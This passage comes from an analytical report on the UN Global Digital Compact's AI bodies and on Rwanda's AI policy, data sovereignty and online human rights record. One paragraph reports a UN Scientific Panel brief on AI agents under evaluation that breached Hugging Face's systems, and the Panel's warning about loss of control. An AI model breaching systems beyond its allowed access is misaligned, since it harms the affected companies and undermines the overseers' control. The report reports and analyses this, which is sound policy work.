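| Digital skills | "Emerging convergence" on building them | National strategies, without numerical targets | Sharpened |
| Review | Need for regular review | High-level review in 2027 | Sharpened |
| Risks of AI | Need for a common understanding | Scientific Panel | New body for an existing aim |
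| AI governance | Regulation and standards as possible tools | Global Dialogue | New |
| Funding for AI skills and capacity | Not mentioned | Request for financing options | New |
| Military uses | Not mentioned | Excluded | New |

Most of the material added after Rwanda left concerned AI institutions and money, which governments disagreed about most. They already agreed on the items carried over from before.

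A match between the Issues Paper and the Compact does not prove that the paper influenced the Compact. Eneström and Gatete summarised what governments had told them, and the same governments then negotiated the Compact, so many of the points would probably have been included without the paper. Guterres had listed several of them in 2021. Eneström also took part in both stages, which makes it harder to separate Rwanda's contribution from Sweden's.

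### The Panel and the Dialogue since 2024

According to the UN, the Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full one is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). Its members found that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear it may be too late to act. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), they also reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves 10% for every other country. This is perhaps the report's most relevant finding for a government such as Rwanda's,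 because connecting people to the internet does not give a country the means to build AI.

In September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable agents. The brief came quickly by UN standards and was much more specific than anything governments had agreed on AI risk in the Compact.

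The Panel's independence soon came into question when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. In June, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, had said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need advice that takes account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. Links to funders add a third pressure, which is hard to avoid because companies and their backers pay for much of the research in the field.

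The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, again came from different regions (UN, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The meeting took place in the same week as two established UN technology events, in line with the 2024 compromise.

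The co-chairs' summary covers AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. These themes are similar to those of the 2023 consultations. Attendance was impressive, but the Dialogue's influence will depend heavily on the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as one sign that summer of growing disagreement between the two countries.

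### Assessments and the coming review

Defenders of the Compact emphasise that countries reached an agreement at all. Guterres called it the first "truly universal agreement" on AI governance, and Zambia's mission credited it with breaking new ground on AI, data and digital public infrastructure. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) saw the Dialogue as a rare opportunity for countries and stakeholders to cooperate when other chances to do so were disappearing.

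Critics consider the Compact too weak. Before the final compromises, Surasky expected a weak framework for cooperation at best. In its *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024), the Indian organisation IT for Change objected to the lack of development finance, the conservative approach to data and the absence of strong human rights protections.

The two sides largely disagree about what a UN text of this kind can achieve. The Compact has succeeded in starting a process. Within two years of its adoption, both AI bodies were operating and the Panel had published findings that any government could use. The critics have the better case on money. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (July 2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, was still asking for financing and measurable progress. No public total is known for what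 the Compact has raised for AI in developing countries.

Progress will also be difficult to measure. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation considered the objectives quantifiable, but this is doubtful for digital skills now that the text no longer gives percentages. Governments plan to hold their first high-level review during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under Rev 3, the Assembly's President would first appoint new co-facilitators during the current session to consult governments on how to conduct the review.

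## Rwanda's own positions on AI governance and digital inclusion

Rwanda's Cabinet approved a national AI policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy* (2023). Gatete was chairing consultations in New York at the time. The deep dive on internet governance had taken place a week earlier, and the one on AI followed five weeks later. Rwanda therefore had its own position on AI before governments discussed the subject at the UN, although it is not known to have presented it there.

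### The National AI Policy

The public summary, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy* (2023), lists five national objectives:

- making Rwanda "Africa's AI Lab and Responsible AI Champion"
- building AI literacy and "21st Century Skills"
- creating an open, secure and trusted system for data
- changing the public sector so that it adopts AI
- speeding up responsible adoption by companies

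Most of this is about economic growth. The ministry divided its work into six priority areas: three "enablers" (skills, computing power and data), two "accelerators" (adoption by government and by companies) and one "safeguard" (ethical guidelines).

Skills account for 21 of the 73 numbered activities, more than any other area. The ministry planned to retrain workers, add AI to the school curriculum, train teachers and create a visa for specialists. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, says skills make up roughly 70% of the policy's substance. That is hard to reconcile with the public summary, where they make up 29% of the activities and four of the 14 recommendations. But he is right that skills came first, and he recalls ICT minister Paula Ingabire describing the emphasis as intentional.

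The ministry relied on AI ethics guidelines from the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority. Mugisha lists their five principles: beneficence (AI should do good), non-maleficence (it should not do harm), autonomy (people should keep control of decisions), justice, and explicability (people should be able to understand how a system works). The ministry planned to make government departments responsible for AI ethics and to revise the guidelines every three years. Mugisha points out that the principles are policy commitments and do not legally bind companies.

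The policy needed $76.5 million over five years, but only $1.2 million was funded or budgeted when The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported on it. This shortfall is probably one reason Rwandan officials consider foreign partners important. Germany's development agency had already helped prepare the policy.

The last of the 14 recommendations is that Rwanda help shape international principles on AI and share "Rwandan perspectives and interests". The ministry named the OECD, UNESCO, the ITU, the African Union and several other organisations as places to do this. It did not name the Compact, though Rwanda's ambassador was co-leading the consultations on it.

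### Data protection and access

Rwanda regulated personal data before it had an AI policy. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) cites Law No. 058/2021 on the protection of personal data and privacy. The National Cyber Security Authority oversees the law, and both local and foreign cloud companies must register with the authority.

Ingabire spoke about inclusion at the national internet forum in Kigali on 3 August 2023. According to the Rwanda Internet Governance Forum, she argued that people need devices, the skills to use them, and useful content and applications, as well as a connection. She described internet access as a basic right and asked telecom companies, regulators and app developers to make it affordable and trustworthy.

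A government minister made this argument, and it was more specific than anything Gatete had signed with Eneström. The Issues Paper that followed four weeks later also covered digital skills, but so many participants had raised the subject that the overlap isn't evidence of Rwandan influence.

### From the Summit to the Africa Declaration

A written submission on the Compact, if Rwanda sent one, would be the best evidence of what it wanted from the text. Its speech at the Summit of the Future on 22 September, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Rwanda National Statement* (2024), is not much help. The speaker thanked the Compact's facilitators without mentioning that Rwanda had provided one of them. The speaker also committed Rwanda to the aspirations of the agreements and referred once to the potential of technology, in a list that included climate change and pandemics, but did not mention AI.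 Speeches at such summits are short and general, so not mentioning AI does not show a lack of interest.

Rwanda was more ambitious in Africa. The French Embassy in Rwanda observed that the government wanted the country to be the continent's AI champion for both political influence and economic benefit, though its AI sector was still young and underfunded. On 3 and 4 April 2025, Kigali hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa, with more than 1,000 participants. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025) reports that President Kagame opened the summit by saying, "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player".

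The summit ended with a declaration, reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The signatories committed themselves to:

- a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, with public, private and philanthropic money
- "sovereign" computing infrastructure across the continent, with affordable access for universities and start-ups
- open African data sets and AI models for areas such as health and farming
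- an "Africa-first" approach when governments buy AI
- an African AI Scientific Panel, and an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa
- national AI policies in line with the African Union's strategy, and rules that let data cross borders

The declaration mentions the Compact only in its preamble, alongside several African strategies and the results of earlier AI summits. It goes well beyond the Compact on money, because governments named a sum in Kigali after asking the Secretary-General for financing options in New York. It is doubtful how firm that sum is. According to the text, the fund "will be established", but The New Times reported that Crystal Rugege, whose Kigali technology centre organised the summit, presented it as an ambition to raise the money.

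The signatories include 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa. One of the few absentees is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Rwanda supports the M23 armed group, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Rwanda* (2026). As host and organiser, Rwanda probably had more influence over this text than over any G-77 statement, so the text is fair evidence of Rwandan priorities, although it also had to suit dozens of other governments.

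### Ingabire's case for regulating by use

Ingabire gave the fullest account of Rwanda's regulatory position on a panel at the AI summit in Delhi on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). She said that the government first looks for the uses of AI that would benefit society most, then writes rules for them. She said an "abstract regulatory framework" might miss the actual risks. Her examples of uses were lesson-planning and assessment tools for teachers, and software that helps community health workers make diagnoses.

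She said Rwanda would not let a foreign company train a system on Rwandan data and leave behind only an application. The company would also have to train Rwandans and develop the system with them, so that they could master it. This matters for regulation too, because a government cannot supervise a system that none of its staff understand.

Ingabire wanted data sovereignty "by design", meaning that the government would decide who may use Rwandan data, and for what, while it is still building its national data hub rather than waiting for a crisis.

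The moderator, Rudra Chaudhuri, then asked whether a global compact on AI was possible. Ingabire thought it was, if it reflected cultural, linguistic and other differences. Countries would agree on some standards that are "non-negotiables" for everyone who builds or deploys AI, and adapt the rest to their own problems. She did not mention the existing Global Digital Compact, which Rwanda had helped to prepare. The question was about AI risk and early warning, so she may have had a different kind of agreement in mind.

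Shared standards and local rules can coexist. Countries could all require developers to test high-risk systems and still set different rules for a diagnostic tool in a rural clinic and one in a teaching hospital. Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase, on the same panel, supported assessing risk use by use but also asked for a global baseline. Her bank operates in more than 100 countries, and consistent rules would make its work much easier.

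It is hard to decide which standards are non-negotiable. Ingabire named none, and a government can cite its national context to weaken almost any rule. The Compact's negotiators had already weakened its language on internet shutdowns this way.

Timing is a second problem. A shared standard has to apply before a developer releases a system, whereas Ingabire described a government that works out its rules from systems it is already building. There are good reasons for her approach:

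- The risks differ. A poor lesson plan wastes an hour, while a wrong diagnosis can kill.
- Rwanda has few specialists, and a broad law that nobody can enforce would protect no one.
- Officials who have seen a system at work are less likely to copy foreign rules that do not fit.

The objections are at least as serious. The first patients and pupils to use a system bear the risks that later rules are meant to prevent. A ministry that has built a service around a system will be reluctant to withdraw that system, particularly if the ministry also promotes AI. Some products arrive without any government decision to use them. Mugisha points out that dealers already import cars with self-driving hardware, although Rwanda has not certified those features. He adds that the law does not settle who is liable if a driver turns them on. He also mentions humanoid robots, which can injure bystanders. He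 wants an AI Act that makes both developers and deployers assess risk continuously, as the European Union requires of providers of high-risk systems.

Ingabire's remarks on data strengthen the case against waiting. Rwanda passed a general data protection law before building its data hub, and she defended that order by arguing that a crisis would be too late. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI in clinics. In July 2026 the UN's Scientific Panel gave a similar warning about AI in general.

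Ingabire also said that her officials try to identify the particular risks of each use, so she was not proposing to ignore them until something goes wrong. The strong part of her argument is that rules should fit the use, but regulators can write such rules in advance, as Rwanda's central bank has since done. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026), issued in June, require banks and other financial firms to assess the impact of a high-risk system before they deploy it, keep an inventory of their AI systems, and monitor them for declining accuracy.

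### Agency, commission and sovereignty in 2026

The Cabinet approved a National AI Agency on 8 June 2026. According to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026), it will be Rwanda's first institution dedicated to AI, and its job is to accelerate AI development, adoption, investment and governance. The 2023 policy had recommended a smaller body, a Responsible AI Office inside the ICT ministry. Mugisha worries that the agency's mandate favours promotion and that its power to make companies comply is unclear. An agency that must both attract and regulate investors will face a conflict of interest unless the law separates the two jobs.

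At the Human Rights Council session that ran from 15 June to 10 July, Rwanda spoke for eight small or poor states that receive help from a UN trust fund to attend. The Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Joint Statement Delivered by Rwanda on Behalf of Beneficiary Countries* is about women and girls in countries with weak connectivity and little technical capacity. The eight asked for training and technology transfer "in line with the SDGs and the Global Digital Compact", but left out the Compact's qualification that transfers take place on mutually agreed terms. This is one of the few times Rwanda is known to have used the Compact to support a request, though it was again speaking for others as well as itself.

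In July, Kagame became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The ITU created the commission, whose 44 founding members include heads of state, company executives and UN officials. allAfrica's *Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026) lists the presidents of Estonia and Iceland among the members. The commission is separate from the two bodies the Compact provides for, and governments did not negotiate its mandate in the General Assembly.

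At the launch on 8 July, Kagame argued that neither governments nor companies could deliver the benefits of AI alone. He cited the Broadband Commission, which he also co-chairs, as the model, and said it had "delivered results" because connectivity had grown on every continent (allAfrica, *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation*, 2026). Connectivity has grown, but cheaper phones and commercial investment would have produced much of that growth anyway, so it is weak evidence for what a commission can do.

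Rwanda also took part in the first Global Dialogue that week. The Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Rwanda Participates in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that a Rwandan minister attended the opening. It describes Rwanda's commitment to inclusive growth but does not mention any proposal for governing AI.

Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva has focused on sovereignty. *Digital Sovereignty* (Nkurunziza, 2026) reports that he urged African countries, at a financial technology forum in Kigali, to take control of the digital infrastructure their finances depend on. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in September he proposed three tests of whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is merely a market for it. Kagame drew the same distinction in 2025, as African participants had in Nairobi in 2022, and it is now probably the most consistent theme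 in Rwandan statements on AI.

In September 2026, Rwanda's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the country would chair the G-77 in 2027. The General Assembly session due to review the Compact opens that year. As chair, Rwanda would speak for the whole group and not only for itself.

### Inclusion at home

Ingabire's 2023 argument implies that her own government should count who has a device and can use it, as well as who has coverage. The AI policy's indicators include the number of professionals trained, people reached by an awareness campaign and AI products on the market, but none measures internet use, device ownership or the gap between women and men. Rwanda could therefore meet every target in the policy while most of its farmers remained offline.

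Conditions for digital inclusion in Rwanda have improved. CIPESA, an African internet policy group, acknowledges in its *Universal Periodic Review* that the country has expanded its digital infrastructure. De Schutter (2026), the UN's expert on extreme poverty, found in *Visit to Rwanda* that poverty fell from 39.8% in 2017 to 27.4%. But for the more than a quarter of the population still in poverty, the price of a smartphone and data is likely to be a serious obstacle even where there is a signal.

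Skills remain scarce, three years after the government made them its priority. UNDP lists low AI literacy, limited advanced talent and high computing costs among the obstacles. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes needing someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language. He could think of only two people in Kigali who could do it, and both were booked for the year. This is one person's account, but such a shortage would matter for inclusion because Ingabire's definition of access included relevant content, and few Rwandans will benefit from AI that works poorly in their language.

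Much of the work also depends on donors. The government's AI Scaling Hub, which supports tools for health, education and agriculture, has about 25 billion Rwandan francs from partners including the Gates Foundation. Foreign money gives funders a say in which uses come first, though it does not rule out the kind of partnership that Ingabire described.

### Human rights online

The Compact is based on the principle that people have the same human rights online as offline. Rwanda's record on this is poor. Human Rights Watch reports that few journalists, activists or opposition members dare to criticise the government in public, and Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Rwanda 2025* refers to broad limits on civic space.

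On 16 December 2022, during Rwanda's year as co-facilitator and ten days after the Nairobi consultation closed, a court sentenced the opposition member Théophile Ntirutwa to seven years in prison for "spreading false information". According to Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2025), the evidence was phone calls in which he told the opposition leader Victoire Ingabire (not the minister) that security forces had tried to kill him. Human Rights Watch argues that the conviction violated human rights law even if his claim was untrue. The case concerns privacy as well as speech, because the court punished him for what he said on the phone. In another case, prosecutors brought state security charges against a group that had tried to follow an online course on peaceful dissent.

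The arrests have continued. According to Human Rights Watch's *Two More Journalists Arrested in Rwanda* (2026), two journalists connected with a YouTube channel were facing charges in June 2026 for reporting on an unofficial detention centre in Kigali. The digital rights network APC has also raised concerns about online surveillance, privacy and the repression of Rwandans abroad.

These cases show a limit of data sovereignty. Keeping data in Rwanda, under Rwandan rules, can protect people from foreign companies but not from their own government. A national data hub could make surveillance easier if the courts and the data protection authority are not independent enough to block it.

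UN human rights experts sent Rwanda's government ten letters about alleged abuses during the latest review period, and it answered none, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026). In the Council's peer review, however, Rwanda accepted 249 of 286 recommendations from other governments (allAfrica's *What to Know As UN Human Rights Council Adopts Rwanda's UPR Review* (2026)), including 26 of the 28 on press freedom and the media, though accepting a recommendation is easy until someone checks whether the government has carried it out.

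The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, reviewed Rwanda on 21 and 22 October 2026. Rwanda had submitted its report for that review, *Fifth periodic report submitted by Rwanda under article 40 of the Covenant* (2025), about six years late.

Some pressure for change now comes from inside Rwanda. On 2 December 2026, media organisations presented a plan for carrying out the recommendations on press freedom. They proposed reforms to the cybercrime law, a legal defence fund, and legal recognition for citizen journalists and social media influencers. Emmanuel Mugisha, who runs the self-regulatory Rwanda Media Commission, said the wording of the constitution's exceptions to free expression "leaves room for abuse" (allAfrica, *Media Freedom*, 2026). He also complained that no one is clearly responsible any longer for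 enforcing the right to information.
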